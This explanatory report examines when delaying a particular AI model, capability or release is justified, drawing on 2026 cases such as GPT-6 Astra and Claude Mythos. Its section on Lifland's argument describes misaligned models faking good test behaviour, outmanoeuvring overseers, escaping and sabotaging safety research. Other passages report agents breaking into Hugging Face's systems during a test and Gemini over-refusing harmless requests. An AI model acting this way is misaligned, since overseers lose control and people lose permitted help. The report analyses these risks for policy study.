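# When is it justified to delay a particular AI model, capability or release?

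## What a targeted delay is and what a case for one must show

A targeted delay is a decision to hold back one named AI model, one of its capabilities or one of its uses, for a stated reason and until a stated condition is met. A developer can hold back a training run, the use of a finished model inside the company, its release to the public, the publication of its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output), or a single function such as searching software for security flaws. One developer may decide on the delay alone, several may agree to it, or a government may order it. A general pause stops or slows all AI development, whatever a particular model can do. A moratorium is a declared stop on a whole kind of activity, by agreement, policy or law.

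Targeted delays became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Nobody had a settled standard for such decisions. Fortune (2026) described two months in which the Trump administration restricted and selectively released advanced models "with few rules or transparency". At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

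### The basic terms

Most companies offer a new model to the public through a product, such as a chat application, or through an interface on which other firms can build. In this kind of release, called general release, the weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. With open weights, anyone can download and run the model, and the company cannot recall the copies. Internal use usually starts before any release, and staff may use the model to help build later ones. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "model release" as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or integrate. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it is holding back a release while its own staff use the model every day.

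A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. To measure hacking ability, evaluators might give the model a program with a flaw they already know about, then record how often it finds the flaw and writes a working attack. That success rate alone does not determine whether to hold the model back. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards or a hold once a model reaches them. These thresholds usually appear in a frontier AI safety framework, a developer's own set of protocols, typically written as if-then commitments. Fixing the level early matters because a company with a finished product and a launch date has a strong motive to decide that the level it set earlier was too cautious.

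A safeguard is any measure that makes a dangerous capability less likely to cause harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run filters that block suspicious ones, check who their customers are, and guard the weights against theft. Safeguards make evaluations harder to interpret, because a model tested in a laboratory with its filters off may do far more than a stranger could get the public version to do.

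A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer has to show how the test results and safeguards support that conclusion, which applies only to the stated use. For example, a safety case for giving a model to fifty vetted security firms does not cover releasing it to everyone.

### The 2023 letter and the general pause

The best-known request for a pause dates from 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000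 signatures.

The signatories based their case on the state of the field. They said that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", that nobody was planning with the care the technology called for, and that not even the builders could understand, predict or reliably control their systems. They also raised concerns about propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of human control over civilisation. None of these arguments could rest on tests of the models that the pause would cover, because those models did not yet exist. To explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that training compute, the total computation that goes into a training run, was a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Under that rule, a laboratory with a large but harmless model would have had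 to stop too.

The institute denied that it wanted to halt AI development in general. Research could continue, existing products could stay on the market, and very few developers had the means to train a model the pause would cover. But the request was general in that it covered every model above a threshold, whatever tests of that model might later show.

A case for delaying one finished model can rest on evidence about that model, because it already exists. Evaluators can test it, outsiders can check whether a rival already sells an equivalent, and software maintainers can estimate how long they need to fix the flaws it finds. Any of them may be wrong, but their claims are specific enough for others to correct. Delaying a training run is harder to justify this way, since the evidence has to come from earlier models. A targeted delay is also easier to carry out. According to Fortune, a July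 2026 letter conceded that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", but a single company doesn't need those tools to withhold its own model.

The drawback of a targeted delay is that it does not change the wider race to build AI. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, made this complaint when OpenAI paused parts of its Astra work in August 2026. He told Axios that keeping humans in charge of their civilisation would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than a delay, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

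A person's view on a general pause in AI development does not settle whether a particular model should be delayed. Someone who opposes a general pause can still support a targeted delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet the same essay says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Conversely, a supporter of a ban may think a particular three-month hold achieves nothing.

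Some proposals fall in between. Under a conditional pause, any developer must stop when its model reaches a set level of danger. The rule is general, but each time it applies it produces a targeted delay, and somebody has to show that the particular model has reached that level.

### An invented example

A hypothetical developer has finished training a model that finds exploitable flaws in widely used software, meaning mistakes that an attacker can use to break in or take control. The developer had planned a general release through a product and an interface, with the weights staying on its own servers. It is now considering delaying that release by three months.

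### Six questions

Whoever proposes such a hold has to answer six questions, and so does anyone asked to judge it.

1. Is the model dangerous enough? What counts is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If a free tool finds the same flaws, the ability may be alarming and the release may still add little. The evidence will also be incomplete. Policymakers face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* terms an evidence dilemma: if they act early they may impose rules that turn out to be useless, and if they wait for strong evidence they may let serious harm happen first.

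2. Would waiting change the outcome? The measure here is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the delay and what would have happened without it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other route to a comparable capability. A state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A volunteer who maintains a piece of free software usually can do none of this, so a hold can end up delaying defenders more than the attackers it was meant for. A substitute also has to be adequate for the task in question. Another model might match this one at finding flaws and be no help in carrying out an intrusion.

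3. What will the time be used for? Three months in which nobody does anything buy three months of postponement. Sometimes that is worth having, but then the proposer should defend it as such. More often the plan is to repair something, for instance through a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have the model and the public does not. For Commey such a window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they get their protection into place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. Handing over the model is not enough.

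4. Does the gain exceed the cost? Delay withholds a useful tool from everyone who would have used it well, including defenders outside the selected group. The developer loses income and perhaps its lead. Commey treats any advantage from delay as one term among several, alongside the benefits of access and the losses that no one can reverse. The comparison should include narrower measures too, such as releasing the model with one function switched off.

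5. Who may decide? The developer knows the model best and also pays for the wait. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of release timing, a laboratory that weighs its private cost of delay against the welfare of defenders can choose a shorter window than the one that would serve defenders best. That is a result about incentives in a simplified model, and it does not show that a government would choose better. It does mean that the developer's own choice of three months is weak evidence that three months is right.

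6. How will anyone check the delay, and what ends it? A hold needs an end condition: a date, an event or a piece of evidence. "Three months" is a date, while "when maintainers have repaired the most serious flaws" is an event, and the two may fall far apart. When OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", a remark that Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, outsiders could not tell from those words what would satisfy the company. Written policies can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults a developer's commitment to pause development "when necessary" because it comes without precise triggers or a process for pausing. For open weights, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tying release decisions to concrete, testable safety criteria, and deferring release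 where a model fails them.

### Why one bad answer can sink the case

A strong answer to one of these questions does not make up for a weak answer to another, because a delay averts harm only if the model is dangerous, waiting makes a difference and the planned work gets done. Suppose a developer is 75 percent sure of each condition. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 percent. A developer can therefore be fairly confident of each condition and still propose a delay that will probably avert no harm.

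A hold with only a modest chance of success can still be justified if the possible harm is very large and the downsides of waiting are small. But if it has no chance of success, the size of the possible harm doesn't matter. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards two weeks into a hold, and everyone who would misuse the first model can use the second, the remaining weeks of the hold won't prevent that misuse, however dangerous the first model is.

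In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works through the same problem for a whole company instead of a single release. A regulator wants to keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe below a ceiling, and also wants no milestone to arrive more than a year late, because by then a rival could catch up. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection would create a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. That takes at least 17.2 months, even with all of the company's computing power. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with the permitted 12-month delay it can last at most 30. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes, no schedule can meet both requirements. A pause that begins after the hazard has exceeded the ceiling cannot undo the breach. The inputs are judgements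 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the figures are better evidence of how the conditions affect each other than of the actual odds.

The 2023 letter had a version of this problem. Asked whether other countries would catch up during a pause, the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that. It also conceded that the necessary governance work would "undoubtedly" take longer than six months, and hoped that the pause would help gather the political will. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that a pause short enough to keep the lead over other countries would end before the governance work was finished. A longer pause would have needed a new answer about rivals.

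Even when the danger is real, a delay can fail for lack of authority or checking. A developer may ignore an order from a body with no power over it, or a court may strike the order down. If nobody can check whether the company is complying, it may keep using the model in the way it promised not to. A delay without an end condition can be abandoned at the first commercial pressure, or it can outlast its reason and become a ban without anyone having made the case for one.

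## Choosing what to delay: training, internal use, release or one capability

The developer in the invented example wants to delay general release by three months. During those months, its own staff could keep using the model, including to write code for the model's successor. If the worst harm would come from that work, delaying the release would not prevent it.

Each stage between deciding to train a model and publishing its weights gives more people access to the model or gives it more to do. A delay is most useful just before an irreversible step, because that is the last chance to correct a mistake.

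### The points at which a delay can fall

Only a delay before training guards against every risk from a model, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist. Anthropic put off a training run in late 2026, partly to protect the future weights better. Such a delay doesn't reduce the risks from existing models, and researchers keep learning in the meantime. Business Today reported that Anthropic's smaller-scale research would continue throughout, so the eventual run may produce a stronger model than the postponed one would have. The company can end the delay whenever it likes, but once it has trained the model, it can undo that only by deleting the weights before anyone copies them.

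After training, a company can delay internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that staff may use a version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers get. Delaying internal use reduces the risk that an employee misuses the model or that the model damages the company's own systems. It also gives testers time to look for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warns about training as well as internal use, and a delay at this point comes too late to prevent problems during training. A company can quickly withdraw a model from its staff, but any code the model has written stays in the company's systems until somebody finds and removes it.

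A company can also let staff use a new model for most purposes but delay its use in research on the next one. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that companies frequently use new models to advance their own research before the public sees them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) separates two sorts of risk in this practice. The first comes from automation, because people oversee less of the work and an AI agent could sabotage safety research or tamper with the company's software in ways that are hard to notice and hard to undo. The second comes from the speed at which capabilities then grow. Delaying this use of the model addresses both risks but does not reduce the risk of misuse by outsiders. Using a model to build its successor is also very hard to reverse, because switching off the older model does not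 remove any flaws it has passed on.

Limited outside access means giving the model to selected customers, testers or defenders. Delaying this access lowers the chance that a partner leaks the model or uses it carelessly, but the developer loses outside scrutiny and defenders can't use the model. Access can also spread beyond the people selected. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. A developer can close unauthorised users' accounts, but it can't take back what they have learned from the model.

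Delaying general release reduces misuse by people the developer knows nothing about. It also prevents rivals from using the model for research or training copies on its answers. It does not affect internal use or thieves who take the weights. The developer can withdraw a model after release, but that does not undo break-ins people have already carried out with it.

A developer that already sells access to a model can still withhold the weights. This stops outsiders from retraining the model to remove its safeguards or running it where nobody can watch for misuse, though people can still misuse the hosted version. Since nobody can recall published weights, publishing them requires the most evidence beforehand.

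The narrowest delay holds back one function and leaves the rest of the model in use. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature, but kept the rest of Gemini available. Users had posted historical pictures that were clearly wrong, including German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected the feature back within weeks, but Google only began restoring it at the end of August. The restored feature used a new image model, went to paying users first, and did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

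Google could do this with little disruption because drawing people is easy to separate from answering questions. Finding software flaws is harder to isolate. A filter that blocks requests to find flaws will hinder attackers, but also maintainers who want to repair their own programs. OpenAI accepted this problem when it restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. Some users may also find a way around the filter. But a developer can restore or remove a function within hours, so delaying a single capability is the easiest kind of delay to correct if it turns out to be a mistake.

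### The gap between internal and public models

Most of the delays that people argue about are delays to general release. In July 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argued in *Beware delaying public deployment*, published in AI Futures Notes, that this may be the wrong stage to delay. He mainly worries that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, could take control of the world, or that a small group of people could use an AI to do so.

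His argument starts from a cycle. A company gives its staff a new model, they use it to build a stronger one, and the company then releases the stronger model to the public. If that model has the goal of seizing control and the ability to do so, it acts on that goal. Otherwise, the company uses it internally to build a successor, and the cycle repeats.

In this simplified picture the catastrophe follows a release, but Lifland argues that by the time anyone debates releasing the dangerous model, it is probably too late to intervene, because the model's goals took shape earlier, when its predecessor did the research that produced it. Once a misaligned model runs all of a company's AI research, it can design its successor to serve its own goals.

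He gives several reasons why a final check at release would fail against such a model. It might behave well in tests to pass them. It might outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Competition between companies or countries would create pressure to release something so useful, whatever the test results. Even if the company withheld it, the model might escape, or somebody might steal the weights and run them elsewhere.

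He illustrates the timing with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, a model fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to that successor, and in 2030 one of its descendants kills off humanity. Intervening only when the killing starts would be more than two years too late. The scenario makes the sequence clear, but it is not evidence that events would follow it.

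Lifland also thinks delay has drawbacks. If the public sees only old models, society has less time to understand what is coming, and only a few people have the strongest tools. Outside researchers can't study or work with the better models.

Delaying a model's release while staff keep using it widens the gap between the models staff have and those the public has. Suppose a developer's staff get a stronger model every four months, and the developer releases each one a month later. The public then has the company's best model for three months out of every four. A three-month hold moves the release to month four, just as staff start using the successor, so the public never has the best model during that cycle. If the developer then releases the successor on its usual schedule, in month five, the public gets two new generations within a month. Lifland considers such sudden jumps dangerous in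 themselves.

Delaying a release might even speed up a company's internal research, because computing power that isn't serving customers can be used for research instead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70 percent, for outside customers, which would leave less for building stronger models.

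Lifland tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. He applies this to Anthropic's Mythos, which he tentatively believes the company should have released soon after training instead of withholding it for months.

### Where the argument holds

In AI Futures Notes, Lifland accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse over weeks or months. He finds the effect unclear over roughly one to five years, because gradual release teaches people what models can do and gives more defenders access to them. In the longer run, he thinks delay is likely to make misuse worse. The effect may also vary by field. He expects attackers to have a greater advantage in biology than in computer security, but he also thinks a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hurting defenders much. He even allows that keeping public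 models permanently behind internal ones might be the best protection against misuse in the near to medium term, because it would give defenders the largest possible lead. Doing so would cost a great deal and take unusual discipline.

Lifland also concedes that other companies can use a released model to automate their own research, or train on its answers, which both hastens dangerous AI and shrinks the leader's advantage. He calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release, but guesses that the benefits still outweigh it, and notes that developers could block the use of their models for frontier AI research. He accepts that delaying release might be a political step towards delaying internal use, but says its supporters should then admit, at least to themselves, that this is the plan.

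These concessions matter a lot for the invented model. A criminal who wants to use it to break into a hospital's network needs access to the model, and he doesn't get that from the developer's researchers having it. A release delay works directly against that harm for as long as he has no substitute, and the cycle argument doesn't contradict this. Lifland's verdict on Mythos likewise depends on his belief that models of that level pose no significant risk of global catastrophe. Someone who worries about damage well short of that could accept everything he says about takeover and still want the hold.

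Giving selected outsiders access can replace some of the scrutiny that a public release would bring. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that Anthropic's models were gaining ability on well-specified tasks at roughly double the earlier pace (estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Customers could not have learned this by using a released model, and it is directly relevant to the risk that concerns Lifland most. But the same post reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lifland thinks selected access misses most of the benefit of a full release, which does more to reveal what a model can do and to make the public aware of it. He is probably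 right about public awareness, but the METR work suggests that a few outsiders with good access can learn more about what happens inside a company than millions of users can.

How far to follow Lifland therefore depends on how much of a company's research the model can do. If it helps only a little, its successor will arrive at about the same time and with about the same flaws whether or not the public has the older model, so the decision to delay release should depend on the risk of ordinary misuse. If the model can do the research without people, delaying release alone won't address the main danger. METR's estimate puts Anthropic somewhere between these cases in late 2026. For the flaw-finding model, the sensible response is to test its ability at AI research as well as at hacking, and to restrict both release and internal research use if it is strong at both. This is consistent with Lifland's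 view, since he objects to delaying release on its own.

Laws may apply to internal use more readily than his examples suggest. One of the rules he says could delay release, and so widen the gap, is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release in most of them, and that some definitions mention internal use explicitly, though a court might read the wording differently.

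### Waiting periods before a model helps build the next one

A waiting period delays a model's use inside the company, where Lifland sees the danger. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included a speed limit on AI that improves AI among his five principles for legislation in November 2026. He also announced a small version at his own company. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the arrangement as experimental. Safety work is exempt and can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use.

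Amodei suggested a longer period for the law, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially, and it would cover any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that one builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to in the near future.

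When a company finishes a stronger model, it normally starts using it right away to help build the next one, so each round of improvement speeds up the following round. A compulsory wait pauses this cycle and lets people study the new model before it influences its successor. Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

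Staff can continue their research with the older model during the wait, so the next model is delayed by less than the waiting period. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays progress by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. With a new model that doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays progress by 7 days and a 90-day wait by 45. If the new model adds only a tenth to the speed, the delay from a 90-day wait is about 8 days. The formula leaves out a lot, such as shortages of computing power, but it explains why rules of this type slow a company most when its models are accelerating research most. The AI Futures Project likes this property, which also means that people who doubt AI will ever speed up research very much have little reason to oppose such rules.

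Lifland ran the proposals through his group's forecasting model. If a wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about 2 months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's 14 days, if it kept to them throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. He estimates that delaying one training run by six weeks while other research continues gains only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. These figures are all medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that what is delayed can matter more than how long the delay lasts.

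Amodei's wording could also weaken the effect. If the rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, a company might improve its model in many small steps, none of which would start the 14-day period. Fourteen days is also not much time to study a new model. METR's work inside Anthropic took about eleven weeks, although it covered the company's research as a whole rather than a single model.

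The exemption for safety work is harder to apply, because some safety work also improves capabilities. A tool that spots errors in a model's reasoning helps people supervise it, but can also supply a training signal that makes the next model better at mathematics. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator who knows less than the company could reliably tell them apart. Its main proposal is to make companies publish the code and results of everything they count as safety research. A company would then gain little by hiding capability work there, since it would pay for all of the work and its competitors would share the benefit. But if companies had to publish too much, they would keep their best methods out of the safety experiments and so learn less about their real models. Auditors could instead inspect what the new model does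 and decide case by case. The group would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them anyway.

Even with publication, the exemption lets the newest and least understood model start in safety research, where a misaligned model could do some of the worst damage. Stix and colleagues warn that a company might unknowingly use a scheming system in place of its safety researchers. Lifland concedes in his July essay that internal use may help a company judge whether its model is aligned, but he would rather see new models start in settings where less is at stake than in AI research. A narrower exemption would address part of the concern by allowing staff to test the new model during the wait, but not allowing the model to carry out safety research itself.

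Some critics object to the people in charge more than to the mechanism. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work, and that Amodei's essay does not say whether anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects to the legal proposal because he thinks the regulator would be its single point of failure and that rules only rich laboratories can afford would protect them from newcomers. Tech Trenches' complaint applies fully to a voluntary rule. Le Pogam's is a reason to limit an agency's discretion to extend the delay, but it matters less for a fixed wait that applies to every frontier company.

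Lifland welcomes waiting periods and wants longer ones. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The public would then probably have a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, whereas developers usually have access first. Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short to have that effect while the company is also holding back general releases, because its researchers can use a new model two weeks after training and the public has no release date. The company has narrowed the gap somewhat by delaying the full internal deployment of one frontier model, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported.

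## Evidence that the model is dangerous enough

A developer that delays a model at any stage has to show that the model is dangerous enough to justify the delay. For the hypothetical flaw-finding model, the developer has to show that the model can find serious flaws and write working attacks, that people who couldn't do this themselves could do it with the model's help, and that some of them would then cause damage they couldn't have caused with other tools. This additional damage is the marginal risk. Most published evidence supports only the first claim, because a developer can test a model's abilities on its own computers but can't give the model to criminals to measure the damage they would cause.

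A model can also be dangerous if it takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. Testers therefore have to assess what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. In 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra because of its capabilities and GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The cheapest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A low score is usually more informative than a high one because most tests are easier than the task people worry about, as the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explained in a 2024 primer. A model that can't answer questions about chemistry is unlikely to guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, but one that answers them all may still be unable to do so.

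Benchmark scores can understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may score low because testers wrote poor prompts or withheld useful tools, so a low score is reassuring only if skilled people tried hard to raise it. A model may score high because it saw similar tasks during training and memorised the solutions.

An outside institute has no product to sell and can look for problems the developer missed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models in its own scenarios, which developers are less likely to have trained their models to pass. Outside testers sometimes work with the developer's filters switched off, which shows what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or bypassed the filters.

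Controlled trials measure whether a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare how many in each group succeed. In the ideal experiment the Carnegie Endowment describes, determined novices would try to make and release a real weapon. Nobody can allow that, so researchers substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty. These trials are slow and expensive, and newer models are often available before the results appear.

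With open weights, testers also have to consider what other people could turn the model into. Before publishing the weights, a developer can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to make it as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the fine-tuned model was still less capable in biology and hacking than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. This is useful evidence, but it can't set an upper limit on the danger, because outsiders will have years to find better training methods.

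An incident is evidence that a behaviour can occur outside a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But an incident doesn't show how often a model would do this, and it is direct evidence only about the models involved. GPT-6 Astra was not one of them, so OpenAI had to build a new test based on the incident to find out how Astra would behave.

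### A randomized trial in biology

The clearest example of the gap between test scores and real help comes from biology. AI models were already doing well on biology benchmarks when Hong and colleagues ran a trial to test whether the models would help beginners at a laboratory bench. They published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

In a randomized trial over the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models, and the other relied on the internet. The main measure was the share of people who completed the whole sequence, which was 5.2 percent in the AI group and 6.6 percent in the internet group.

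With about 76 people in each group, those percentages mean that four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the other. A difference of one person is too small to show whether the models helped, hurt or had no effect. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from the AI group doing 9 percentage points worse to doing 6 points better, and an extra 6 points would nearly double the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

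In the trial, the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, even though their benchmark scores might have suggested they would. Knowing the answer to a question about cell culture is different from keeping cells alive. But the trial is weak evidence for releasing a model finished in late 2026. Such a model would be several generations newer and may give better advice, to people who have had another year to learn how to use it.

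The result is also weak evidence about the hypothetical flaw-finding model. A biology student has to carry out a model's instructions by hand, but a model can do the work of a software attack itself. The gap between doing well on a test and causing harm is therefore smaller in computer security, but it remains because real targets have staff who notice intruders, and a criminal still has to get past the developer's safeguards and find a way to profit.

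### If-then commitments

Developers use if-then commitments to tie test results to required actions. In the Carnegie Endowment's version, a model with a certain capability must have certain safeguards, and the developer delays deployment or development if those safeguards aren't ready. Its main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, a developer could offer that model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

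People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on such a rule. Those who expect them soon will expect the rule to require safeguards soon, while those who think they will never arrive will expect it to require little more than testing. But the rule works only if the developer notices in time that a model has reached the threshold, and tests can only estimate whether it has. A developer can allow for this by acting when a model gets close to the threshold. Google had an early warning level for this purpose in 2025. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro passed that level for cyberattacks. Google then said that a version due within months might reach the critical level, and that it had sped up its work on safeguards.

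Companies have worded the duty to hold back a model in different ways, and some have changed their wording. Under OpenAI's original 2023 framework, the company could deploy only models rated medium or lower after accounting for safeguards, and could continue developing only those rated high or lower. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, the company must have such safeguards during development too. OpenAI can therefore develop and sell a Critical model under the newer rule if its leaders judge the safeguards good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI (2026) kept this framework as its foundation when it published a separate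 document on European and Californian law in May 2026, but was rewriting the framework by August.

Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put deployment or development on hold or adopt additional measures such as more precise tests. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026, arguing that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. This argument is about whether a delay would achieve anything, and it applies however dangerous the model is. Anthropic could therefore agree with a critic about every test result and still deny that it had a duty to pause.

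### Who has to prove what

Even with a well-worded threshold, tests can be inconclusive, and the decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the rule is "hold if danger is shown", the developer may release the model unless someone who wants a delay can show that it is dangerous. If the rule is "hold unless safety is shown", the developer has to show that the model is safe before going ahead. The two rules lead to the same decision about a model that is clearly harmless or clearly dangerous, but to opposite decisions about one that nobody has tested properly.

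Who bears the burden of proof also affects developers' reasons to test. If critics must prove danger, a developer that tests less will find fewer problems and can release sooner. If the developer must prove safety, it has a reason to test thoroughly, but also to choose tests it expects the model to pass. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug companies are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products. They want governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds for AI, with margins of safety to allow for uncertainty.

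The main objection to demanding proof of safety is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use, so a strict rule would block every release. A safety case partly avoids this problem because it covers only a stated use. Demanding proof of danger instead is risky mainly because the most convincing proof is a disaster. Waiting for that proof is riskiest before a step that is hard to reverse, so it makes sense to demand more evidence of safety before such steps than to apply one rule to every decision.

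During 2026, OpenAI moved towards requiring proof of safety. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Staff who want to proceed therefore have to justify doing so. But OpenAI still decides whether their case is good enough, and the two Astra decisions show how much outsiders can learn about that judgement.

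### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

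According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before the announcement, after a few days of internal tests and assessments by experts. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It gave no test scores, so readers couldn't tell whether Astra had only just raised concern or had easily beaten every test.

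The phrase "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on showing that Astra was not Critical, so OpenAI slowed down without first establishing that it was. This was reasonable as a first response, since the company could reverse a pause in internal work within days if later tests were reassuring. It would have been a weak basis for a delay of many months.

Later in August OpenAI also suspended some training. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned run would wait until it had more evidence of alignment. Outside reactions were mostly favourable. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases. She thought a laboratory should delay for as long as it needs to meet a reasonable safety standard. Andrew Freedman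 of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, thought the effort was legitimate, but expected its length to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

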